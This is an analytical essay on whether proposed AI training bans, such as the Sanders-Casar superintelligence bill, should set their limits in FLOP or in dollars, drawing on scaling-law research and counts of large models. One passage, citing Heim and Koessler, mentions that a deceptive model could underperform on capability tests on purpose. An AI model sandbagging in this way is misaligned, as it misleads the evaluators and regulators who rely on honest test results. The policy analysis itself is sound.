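Unlike the state bills, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in Congress on 23 September 2026, would stop developers from training some models. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause work on "advanced AI systems". *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the sponsors' detailed summary includes in this class any system whose training took at least 10^25 operations, the same number as the European threshold.

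The pause would start immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, which is consistent with a limit based on size.

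Stan's account of the summary doesn't mention a cost test. The sponsors' shorter outline, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, has no figure for computing or cost. Neither does their first announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Other pause proposals, such as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, also set their training limits in FLOP. No known pause proposal combines 10^25 FLOP and $100 million in one rule.

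The bill also has a second test, based on what a system can do. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical commentary, describes a list of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that showed any one of them. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly speed up AI research. Reason notes that the bill's sponsors say today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", and concludes that the bill would outlaw systems already in use. On that reading, a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP could also be illegal.

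The penalties run to 20 years in prison, and Reason notes that they cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Fortune's *"It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down'"* (2026) says the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Still, the penalties are a reason for a law of this kind to set its limit in operations rather than dollars. A developer who could go to prison needs to know before training starts whether the run is legal, and that should not depend on a prosecutor agreeing about the average price of a chip-hour.

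## The argument for limiting the size of training runs

Pause advocates want to prevent dangerous capabilities, and a limit in FLOP does this only indirectly. The case for it has four premises:

1. Nobody can reliably measure a model's dangerous capabilities before the model exists.
2. Training compute tracks capability well enough to stand in for danger.
3. Developers can estimate compute before a run starts, and outsiders can check it.
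4. Few organisations can afford very large runs, so a limit burdens few people.

If all four premises hold, governments have a reason to limit the size of training runs. Much of the supporting research is about oversight, though. Heim and Koessler defend versions of these premises, as do Pistillo and colleagues, but both groups conclude that large runs should trigger reporting and testing. The same premises would have to be stronger to justify a ban.

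### Testing a model before it exists

Pistillo and colleagues say that developers can reliably determine a model's capabilities only after training it. They give the example of arithmetic in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. Smaller versions scored close to zero on addition, subtraction and multiplication, and then performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Extrapolating from the smaller versions would not have predicted this jump.

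Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for an answer that is nearly right. On a finer scale, the improvement might look gradual and predictable. Pistillo and colleagues reply that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter, such as whether a self-driving car crashes.

Forecasting has also improved. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) presents a formula that predicts benchmark accuracy directly from training FLOP. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested a similar method, using models trained with less compute to predict the score of the one trained with the most. On the benchmark it studied, the forecasts were useful if some of those models had used at least about a hundredth of the target's compute, and unreliable otherwise.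 A developer planning a run of 10^25 FLOP would therefore want results from models trained with at least 10^23 FLOP, which any large company has.

So the premise is too strong if it covers every capability. But a developer can fit such a curve only for an ability that already has a test and that smaller models show to some degree. The dangerous abilities that most worry pause advocates may not meet either condition.

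Tests can also understate what a finished model can do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that leading models scored higher on seven hard benchmarks when they were given more computing power to answer the questions. With the computing budgets that evaluators typically use, the models scored meaningfully below what they could achieve in advanced mathematics and on tests of hacking ability. Heim and Koessler also say that it is hard to prove a model lacks a capability, and that a company could make its model underperform on purpose or a deceptive model could do so itself.

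*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that if nobody can predict which abilities appear at which scale, nobody can know where to set the limit. The argument for limits assumes both that capabilities are hard to predict and that compute is a usable proxy for them. These premises are in tension, because the less predictable capabilities are, the worse compute is as a proxy. They are compatible only if compute predicts a model's general ability fairly well and its particular dangerous skills badly. A limit would then restrict general ability in the hope of restricting the dangerous skills too.

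### Compute as a stand-in for danger

Heim and Koessler divide the connection between compute and danger into three links. More compute lowers a model's loss (its prediction error), lower loss tends to mean greater capability, and greater capability tends to mean more risk. The first link is the best established, and the formulas that describe it are called scaling laws. None of the links is exact, so Heim and Koessler treat compute as a crude proxy.

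Hooker's main evidence is that some small models are more capable than much larger ones. Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion parameters, scored well below Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion. Aya 23 8B easily beat BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5% as many parameters. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, the best daily scores among models of up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to 77% in two years. More and more of the large models on the leaderboard scored below the best small one.

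These comparisons overstate the problem for a FLOP limit because they are based on parameter counts. Falcon 180B has 22 times as many parameters as Llama-3 8B, but its developers trained it on about 3.5 trillion tokens, while Meta used about 15 trillion for the smaller model. By the usual formula, Falcon took only about five times as much compute. The small models in Hooker's pairs are also newer than the large ones, so part of the difference comes from better methods and data.

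Heim and Koessler reply that a developer cannot choose to use less compute and keep the same capabilities, because the available methods are fixed at any given time. Better methods reduce the compute needed, but they arrive gradually. Regulators only need the compute threshold to identify models that deserve a closer look, and they can update it as methods improve and combine it with other measures, such as capability tests.

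A newer criticism is that the largest pretraining runs no longer produce the biggest gains. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) cited reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been disappointed with their latest large runs, perhaps because good training text was running short. Companies were turning to "reasoning" models, which do more computing on a problem before they answer. Caputo warned that if progress continued this way, laws triggered by the scale of pretraining would lose effectiveness just as the risks grew. More companies could also reach the frontier, in which case regulators would no longer be able to track the important models by watching a few large developers.

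OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, fits this account. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5 and still outperformed it on many useful tasks, including coding. It attributes this to new post-training methods, which let a developer cut pretraining about tenfold for the same performance. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training matches one with $200 million of pretraining. A $100 million limit would ban only the more expensive of these two equally capable models.

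GPT-4.5 had already been a disappointment. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI said he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

Epoch AI expected the drop in training compute to be temporary. Post-training had been such a small share of the total that developers could multiply it without adding much compute overall, but once it became a large share, tripling it would nearly triple the total. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. If post-training does grow this much, a limit on total training compute would regain some of its effectiveness, but a limit on pretraining compute alone, the measure Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024, would not.

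### How well compute predicts scores now

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) is the most direct recent test of how compute affects performance. It analysed the scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Its regression separates the effect of compute from the effects of release period, developer and the peculiarities of each model. With release period and developer held fixed, ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2 (an increase of 0.79 in log-odds), so a model that scored 50% would score about 69%.

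Compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models, but it accounted for 77% of the performance of the best model in the earliest period, Llama 2 70B, and 88% for the best in the latest, GPT-4.5. A well-made small model can outperform a badly made large one, but no model in these data reached the top without a great deal of compute.

This is good evidence for a limit. If most progress at the frontier came from bigger runs, stopping bigger runs should slow it, and Mertens and colleagues expect frontier progress to slow if compute stops growing. But the figures of 77% and 88% describe two models, and the data end five months before GPT-5 came out. GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5, the best model in the sample, on many tasks with less compute.

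They also found large differences in efficiency among models from the same developer. After controlling for release period, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th. If that gap held near the limit, an efficient run of 10^25 FLOP could match an inefficient one of 4 × 10^26.

A ban therefore depends less on the average model than on the best one that somebody could build below the limit. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated nearly this in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They used data from about 7,000 models to estimate the score that only the top 2% exceed at each level of pretraining compute, after whatever post-training the models received. At 10^24 FLOP, that score was 56% on MMLU-Pro and 54% on the hardest problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics.

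They then checked whether ceilings fitted to older models still held for newer ones. The ceilings held on four of six benchmarks, where the share of newer models above the ceiling stayed within two percentage points of the expected 2%, but the ceiling in mathematics kept rising.

Zhang and colleagues also retested Hooker's claim about small models. Over the period they studied, the attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on the MATH problems, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Hooker's claim held for mathematics but much less so for broad knowledge, where larger models kept their advantage. If dangerous skills such as hacking and AI research are more like mathematics, as seems likely, a compute limit is a weaker safeguard against them than the four stable benchmarks suggest.

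*Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) found a similar split. Beyond 10^24 FLOP, each tenfold increase in compute added about 12 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The trend on MATH was steeper but much noisier. Denain had to leave out many of the best models, including OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, because nobody had a compute estimate for them. Reasoning models are the most likely to break the trend, so their absence may make the link between compute and accuracy look stronger than it is.

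None of these benchmarks measures danger itself. Hooker notes that two models with the same FLOP count can pose very different risks if only one has had safety training. Some specialised models are dangerous with very little compute. Pistillo and colleagues describe MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that researchers redirected to search for toxic molecules. In under six hours, it found tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical agents. Heim and Koessler would cover such models with other rules, so the case for a FLOP limit applies only to general-purpose models.

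### Counting in advance and checking afterwards

Compute is easier to verify than capabilities. Developers can estimate it from their plans, and cloud companies already record chip-hours to bill their customers. Heim and Koessler note that these companies could confirm a developer's compute without seeing its data or the design of its model. A capability test requires access to the model, and two competent testers may disagree about the result.

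Hooker objected that the rules of the time did not define FLOP well enough. It was unclear how to count the FLOP for a model that combines several separately trained models, or for a product that passes a question through several models in turn. A model might also pass from one developer to another between stages of training, or train on machines belonging to many people. The European Commission has since settled some of the counting rules for the AI Act. Hooker thinks training spread across many owners' machines may be impossible to trace, and better definitions would not help much with that.

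Heim and Koessler think the exact counting method is not critical, because the compute used in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. That is reasonable for a reporting rule, where a twofold error means some unnecessary paperwork or a report that arrives one model late, but under a ban the same error could determine whether a run is a crime.

Outside checks are also much weaker in practice than in principle, because many developers do not publish their training compute. To find unannounced models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI searched benchmark rankings for models that scored at least as well as the weakest models known to exceed that threshold. An inspector who had to use this method would be judging capability after training, which a compute limit is supposed to avoid. Outsiders can check compute only if the law gives them access to records of how developers use their chips.

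### Who bears the burden

A training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million on H100s rented at $2 an hour each, more than most universities and start-ups can spend on one run. But the number of models this large is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* counted more than 30 above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, with about two new ones a month during 2024. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030.

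These forecasts count models rather than developers, and one developer may train several. They also assume the runs stay legal. Even so, they show that more developers will probably have a reason to resist or evade a limit as computing gets cheaper.

The larger weakness is that the argument overlooks the burden on people other than developers. A reporting rule mostly takes up the developer's staff time, but a ban also deprives everyone who would have used the model, a far larger group than the few who could afford the training run. Supporters can answer that these same people face the risk and had no say in it. That may well justify the ban, but it doesn't show that the burden is small. The small number of developers does suggest that a limit would be easier to enforce, because inspectors would have fewer companies to watch.

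### From a filter to a ban

Heim and Koessler's defence of compute as a first filter does not apply to a ban. They argue that cruder proxies should trigger requirements that are less burdensome and easier to reverse. They would allow some precautions based on compute alone, such as strong security for a model's weights, provided that developers could drop them if the model turned out to be safe. The AI Act lets a developer argue that its model is safe. Under a ban there is no model to examine, so a mistaken ban is much harder to discover than a mistaken request for a report.

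A simple calculation shows how far apart the two standards can be. Let p be the probability that a run leads to a catastrophe, H the harm it would do and B the benefit of the model if all goes well. If a ban would prevent the catastrophe, it is worthwhile when:

p × H > B

A reporting rule costs some smaller amount, c, and prevents only a fraction of the harm, r. It is worthwhile when:

p × r × H > c

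Suppose a catastrophe would do 1,000 times as much harm as the training runs would do good. Suppose also that a ban would prevent all of the harm but give up all of the benefit, while a reporting requirement would prevent a tenth of the harm and reduce the benefit by a thousandth. The ban is then justified if the probability of catastrophe is above 1 in 1,000, and reporting is justified if it is above 1 in 100,000. These numbers are invented, but similar ones would also leave a wide range of risk that justifies reporting but not a ban. A higher estimate of the harm lowers both thresholds. If the ban is a temporary pause, its threshold is lower still, because the benefits are delayed instead of lost.

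Supporters of a ban can reasonably reply to Heim and Koessler that using a compute threshold to select models for testing achieves little if the tests cannot yet reliably detect dangerous abilities. Testing also comes too late if the danger begins during training, for instance because someone could steal the model. The case for a ban therefore rests mainly on distrust of the tests. People who think the tests work tolerably well, or soon will, have little reason to go beyond using the threshold as a filter.

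A ban would also make the statistics that support it less reliable. Hooker cites Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The developers in Mertens and colleagues' data could always buy more compute, and few had a strong reason to stay below any particular amount. Under a ban, they would put their best researchers to work on getting more out of 10^25 FLOP. Compute would probably still matter, but no one could tell from past data how much.

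A limit can fall between a reporting requirement and an absolute ban. Pistillo and colleagues describe proposals for an upper threshold that developers could cross only with strong evidence of safety, or as part of an international research consortium. Such a threshold is still precautionary and gives developers a way to correct a mistake, but it depends on someone being able to recognise good evidence of safety.

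### Choosing a number

The four premises are compatible with a wide range of limits. Hooker complained in 2024 that no policy with a compute threshold came with a justification for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over a larger or smaller number. Heim and Koessler distinguished between thresholds for models below the frontier at the time (10^24 to 10^25 FLOP), at the frontier (10^25 to 10^26 FLOP), and beyond it. A lower threshold gives a wider margin of safety but also covers a larger number of harmless models.

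The benchmark data do not show where to set the limit, because the fitted curves are smooth. Denain's trend adds about 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, with no sudden change. To choose a limit, a government would have to decide what level of capability is too dangerous, estimate the least compute that a skilled developer would need to reach it, and lower that estimate to allow for later improvements. Heim and Koessler suggest a margin of about a factor of ten for better post-training, so a government that placed the danger at 10^26 FLOP would set the limit at 10^25. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty bans runs above 10^24 FLOP, partly out of this kind of caution.

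The $100 million figure has less support than either. Only the premise about who can afford a large run concerns money, and it supports any limit too high for universities and small companies to afford. A $20 million limit would meet that condition about as well and, at $2 per H100-hour, would allow only 10 million H100-hours of computing instead of 50 million.

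## What the two limits would stop and what they would allow

When campaigners first called for a pause in March 2023, a ban on training runs of 10^25 FLOP or more would have covered one known model, GPT-4, which came out that month. It was the first model trained with that much compute, according to Epoch AI. Today the same ban would cover dozens of models, and it would stop developers from training new ones with anywhere near as much compute as their largest existing models. The largest training runs now exceed the $100 million limit too, but by a smaller margin.

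### How many models exceed each limit

By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. They came from 12 developers in four countries: seven American companies, three Chinese ones, Mistral in France and Aramco in Saudi Arabia. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had trained 19 of the 33.

That count is now a year and a half old. At the 2024 pace of about two new models a month, the total would be close to 70 by the end of 2026. Outsiders can do little better than extrapolate, because, as Ritchie (2026) points out in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, half the models in a chart of training compute have no estimate, including almost every leading model of the past year.

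Even the 2025 count is uncertain. Epoch AI listed 22 more models that it believed were below 10^25 FLOP, but it could not rule out that they were above it. When developers had published too little, it inferred compute from benchmark scores. In a test on models whose compute was known, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B, it gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. A regulator relying on this method would have wrongly accused the developer of exceeding the limit.

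Nobody seems to publish a count of models that cost more than $100 million, but Epoch AI's table, which gives a figure in FLOP for 25 of the 33 models, is enough for a rough one. At $2 per H100-hour, $100 million pays for 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and only Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26) and Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) are above that. GPT-4.5 is just under the limit, at about $89 million. At $4 per hour, $100 million pays for 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Eight models are above that amount, and two more are almost exactly at it.

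Using historical prices can also change whether a training run exceeds the $100 million limit. Stanford's AI Index estimated that Google's Gemini Ultra cost $191 million, a figure reproduced by Voronoi, a data graphics site. Epoch AI estimates that the same model used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost $69 million at $2 an hour.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. This forecast is the best available substitute for a current count of models that cost over $100 million to train. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs $139 million at $2 per H100-hour, so a few dozen is a fair guess, though it may be too high because newer chips do more computing per dollar.

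### From a freeze to a rollback

In 2023, a ban on training runs above 10^25 FLOP would have roughly frozen the size of the largest runs. Most developers could have carried on as before, but nobody could have trained a successor to GPT-4 with more compute. The largest run with a published estimate is now xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, fifty times the limit.

Some newer models are probably larger still. A contributor to *My picture of the present in AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggests about 10^27 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The estimate is based on the hardware a leading company had in late 2025. In three months, 200,000 H100s running in the 8-bit format at 40% utilisation would perform about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. Because this calculation shows only what Anthropic could have done, it is weak evidence of the compute actually used to train Mythos.

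The most expensive run is closer to the dollar limit. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch AI's data to show that the cost of the most expensive run has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 cost $40 million, so a tenfold increase would bring the cost to about $400 million, or four times the limit.

Either limit would therefore require new models to be smaller than some that people already use. The loss of capability would be much less than one might expect from a fiftyfold cut in compute. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model released in April 2026, took an estimated 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the 10^25 limit. It scores 149.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks, while GPT-5, which took an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, scores 150.0. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released the day before DeepSeek's model, scores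 161.3. The top score has been rising by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, so DeepSeek was about ten months behind.

That comparison probably understates how much the limit would restrict developers. The compute estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, and another 3 × 10^23 FLOP would put the model above the limit. DeepSeek also worked in a field where other companies were training much larger models. Epoch AI notes that a competitor who learns what works at the frontier could replicate the results for a fraction of the original cost. Under a worldwide ban, no one would run those larger experiments for others to learn from.

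The rollback would apply only to new models. For example, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets people keep using models trained before it takes effect, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. This favors companies that already own large models, because newcomers could not legally train comparable ones. It also makes the rules on updating old models especially important, because an update could produce a better system than any new run under the limit.

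### How fast a large data centre reaches 10^25 FLOP

Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, had about 946 megawatts of power for its computing hardware in early November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. At about 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent, that is enough for 946,000 of them:

946,000 × (4 × 10^14 FLOP/s) ≈ 3.8 × 10^20 FLOP/s

10^25 / (3.8 × 10^20) ≈ 26,000 seconds ≈ 7.3 hours

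A higher estimate from Epoch AI gives the site 1,246 megawatts and 1.475 million H100-equivalents, which would cut the time to 4.7 hours.

Nobody would plan a run this way, because so many chips would lose a lot of time waiting for each other, and the owner may divide a site among many jobs or customers. A developer with 30 days would need only about 9,600 H100s for a run of 10^25 FLOP, or 1% of the smaller estimate for Colossus 2. The rest of the site could train nearly a hundred other models with the same amount of compute in that month, and a limit on the size of each run would allow all of them if each stayed just below it.

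Companies spend most of their research computing budgets on work other than final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million on the final runs for released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. Some of those runs may have exceeded a limit, but a developer could continue many of the smaller experiments during a pause.

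### Seven cases

The table applies each limit to seven kinds of work, assuming that an H100 chip rents for $2 an hour and runs at 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

| Case | Compute and cost | Ban above 10^25 FLOP | Ban above $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| New frontier model | 5 × 10^26 FLOP, $694 million | banned | banned |
| New model the size of DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 FLOP, $5.6 million | allowed | allowed |
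| Post-training of an existing frontier model | 10^24 FLOP, $1.4 million | banned if earlier training counts | banned if earlier training counts |
| Serving existing models or using them inside AI companies | no training | allowed | allowed |
| Small model trained on a large model's outputs | about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, $2 million | allowed unless the large model's training counts | allowed unless the large model's training counts |
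| Specialised scientific model | 2 × 10^25 FLOP, $28 million | banned unless the rule covers only general-purpose AI | allowed |
| New model using much better future methods | 9 × 10^24 FLOP, $12.5 million | allowed | allowed |

The two limits give clearly different results only for the scientific model, because it is the only new run between 10^25 and 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The uncertain results depend on what the drafters decide to count.

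Both limits are meant to stop the training of new frontier models. Such a model would be about the size of Grok 4, and only a few companies could pay for it. It would exceed both limits under any reasonable assumptions about rental prices and counting methods.

A new model trained with as much compute as DeepSeek-R1 would be legal under both limits, and it could be far better than R1. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, took an estimated 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP and scores 146.6 on Epoch AI's index. Grok 4, released five months earlier, scores 147.1 and took about 120 times as much compute. Epoch AI allows for an error of up to tenfold in the compute estimate for DeepSeek-V3.2 and about thirtyfold in the one for Grok 4, but neither error alone would account for the difference. The limit of 10^24 FLOP in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban a run the size of DeepSeek-V3.2's.

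A limit based only on size would allow the run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP even if better methods made the resulting model as capable as one that would take 10^27 FLOP today, because the number of operations doesn't measure how well the developer used them.

European law partly addresses this by letting the European Commission designate models below the threshold. Under the Commission's guidance on AI agents, a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in that decision. This works for an oversight law, where officials can examine the model and then impose duties, but a ban would have to stop a training run before it finished. PauseAI's proposed ban on models expected to exceed GPT-4 would do that if the developer forecast honestly, but it would also stop the new model the size of R1, and probably many much smaller ones.

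### Adding up compute across stages

Whether post-training an existing frontier model with 10^24 FLOP would be legal depends on where the count starts, and there are at least three possible starting points.

If the rule counts each run separately, the total is 10^24 FLOP and the work is legal. But then a developer could divide one large run into several stages. Four stages of 9 × 10^24 FLOP would each be legal, although together they come to 3.6 × 10^25, so a ban that counted this way would be easy to avoid legally.

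If the rule counts everything that went into the model, the total for a model the size of Grok 4 is 5.01 × 10^26 FLOP and the work is illegal. The AI Act measures a model's size this way. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) quotes Article 51 as referring to the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training". The word "cumulative" prevents developers from avoiding the limit by splitting a run, but a ban with the same wording would also stop them from repairing models that are already over the limit. Even a tiny update to make such a model refuse dangerous requests would be an offence.

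The third way is to count only the compute used for the modification and give it a separate limit. The Commission sets its threshold for modified models at a third of the original model's compute. That is sensible for deciding who should do the paperwork, but it would leave a large gap in a pause. For a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a third is about 1.7 × 10^26, so a company could add about seventeen times the pause's whole limit and still count as only modifying the model.

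A fixed allowance avoids this. The work in this case would use ten times Scher and colleagues' allowance of 10^23 FLOP, whatever the size of the original model. Drafters also need to state whether the allowance applies to each update or to all updates since the ban began. Otherwise, a developer could reach the same 10^24 FLOP through ten updates of 10^23 FLOP each.

The effect of a dollar limit also depends on which costs count. The post-training costs $1.4 million on its own, and about $695 million with the original run included. If a rule charged all of a company's research computing to its released models, and the company divided its spending as OpenAI did in 2024, each model's total would be about ten times the cost of its final run. A $100 million limit would then stop final runs above $10 million, or 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, making it stricter than the 10^25 FLOP limit.

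Regulators also have to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 as a single model because R1 is V3 with further post-training. It chose this rule partly because nobody could track every variant, but it concedes that some variants are significant in their own right.

The question has come up under the AI Act, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, a review by an Irish research lab, considers two OpenAI models, Luna and Sol. If Luna is the base for Sol, OpenAI may not have to publish a separate summary for Sol unless the two differ enough to be separate models. AIAL intends to treat such cases as separate in future. Under a ban with cumulative counting, the base model's training compute would count toward the variant's total either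 way.

*Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on regulating the use of models after training, cites four techniques that could produce frontier capabilities below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using far more computing than usual when the model answers questions. The first three reuse earlier work, and a cumulative rule can deal with most of that reuse by counting the training behind every part of the new model. It can't cover the fourth, which involves no training.

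The law also needs a line defining the unit it counts. Chips often perform a multiplication and an addition as one combined step, and some developers report the number of steps. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that Epoch AI counts each step as two FLOP. By that count, a run of 9 × 10^24 combined steps uses 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If the law limited "operations" without defining them, a developer could report the lower number, which is under the 10^25 limit.

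The effect of the limits also depends on when they start. Epoch AI's June 2025 list included Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training and had an estimated total of 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A ban that began during such a run would need to specify whether the developer had to stop at once and whether it could use the unfinished model.

### Training on another model's outputs

In distillation, the small model's own run can be far below either limit. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, and a model with 400 billion active parameters writes 1 trillion of those tokens. Training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and writing takes about 2:

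Training: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

Writing: 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 8 × 10^23 FLOP

The total is about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP under the Commission's rules, which leave out the large model's training. If the developer privately generated ten times as much text and kept the best tenth, generating the text would take 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the total would rise to 8.7 × 10^24. The Commission's rules can therefore bring a very selective developer close to the 10^25 limit, but the ordinary version of this case stays well below it.

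A stricter rule could count the large model's training toward the distilled model's total. Every model distilled from a frontier model would then be illegal, however small. But web text already contains a good deal of writing by AI models. If training on any amount of it counted as distillation, the ban would cover nearly every new language model, so the law would have to depend on whether the developer set out to copy a particular model.

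New York's original RAISE Act set an intermediate threshold of $5 million for distilled models. At $2 per H100-hour, that buys 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The small model in this example costs about $2 million, so it would have fallen below the threshold.

### Using models that already exist

Neither limit covers inference, the running of a finished model. *Beyond Training* compared the existing rules on training compute and found that none imposes any obligation on inference. A company could stop all training above 10^25 FLOP and still use all its chips to serve customers or help its own researchers.

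Allowing this lets people keep the existing models they rely on. MIRI says it set its threshold to let the world have the most advanced AI it can without a substantial increase in catastrophic risk, and it does not think today's frontier models are dangerous in that sense. But it cites anecdotal evidence that AI has begun to speed up research significantly inside AI companies. A pause on large runs alone would let that research continue, with many idle chips available for it, and better training methods would make a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP more dangerous. The draft treaty therefore restricts research as well.

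A law would also have to distinguish running a model from training it. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a task and then learns from the ones that scored well. If a law counted only the learning step, it would miss the computing that produced the attempts. The Commission's general rule counts whatever contributes to the model's capabilities, which should include that computing. It is less clear how to treat answers that a company generates for paying customers, saves, and trains on a year later. A law could count the computing used for those answers once the company trains on them, but the company would then have to keep records of work that was not training when it happened.

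Borrowing the definition of a general-purpose model from the EU's AI Act would open a much larger gap, because it excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". That exclusion makes sense in a law about products, but it would defeat the purpose of a ban on training, since every new model is in development before anyone sells it. A company could train a model with 10^27 FLOP, never release it, and use it to design the next one. To prevent that, the ban has to make the training itself an offence, whether or not it leads to a product.

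### Specialised scientific models

PauseAI's treaty restricts only general AI systems, so it would allow a 2 × 10^25 FLOP training run for a scientific model that only predicts the properties of materials. The Sanders-Casar bill would pause the same run, because it reportedly covers any system above its compute threshold. The run would cost $28 million, so the $100 million limit would allow it whether that limit covered all systems or only general ones.

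Epoch AI searched for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in biology, audio and game-playing, and had found none as of June 2025. The only models on its list besides language models were three video generators, OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3. A limit on all AI would stop companies from training successors to these at the same scale, although few pause advocates mention video as a reason for a pause.

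It is also hard to say which models count as specialised. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that ESM3, a model for designing proteins, belongs in the AI Act's strictest class. Training ESM3 took only 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold, but the paper points out that the Commission could designate it anyway. If that argument can be made about a protein model, the developer of a larger scientific model could not be confident that a ban on general-purpose AI would exempt it.

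Drafters could base an exemption on a model's purpose or on its training data. The draft treaty invites exemptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. An exemption for medical purposes is easy to explain to the public, but a company could claim it for a general model that also answers medical questions. A test based on data is easier to check. President Biden's executive order used one to set stricter rules for biological models, not to exempt them. A pause that exempted such models from its limit would need separate rules for biological risk that did not depend on 10^25 FLOP or $100 million.

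## Why a fixed limit weakens over time

A limit of 10^25 FLOP weakens over time because developers keep learning to train better models with the same number of operations. A $100 million limit weakens faster because chips also get cheaper. Neither limit stops companies from buying more chips, and the more chips they have, the bigger the jump in the size of training runs if someone lifts or breaks the limit.

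### Better methods and data

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how quickly the FLOP needed for a given capability fall. If they fall by a factor of g each year, a capability that takes C FLOP today will take C/g after one year and C/g² after two. After t years it will take:

C / g^t

Setting g^t equal to k gives the time it takes for the requirement to fall by a factor of k:

t = log k / log g

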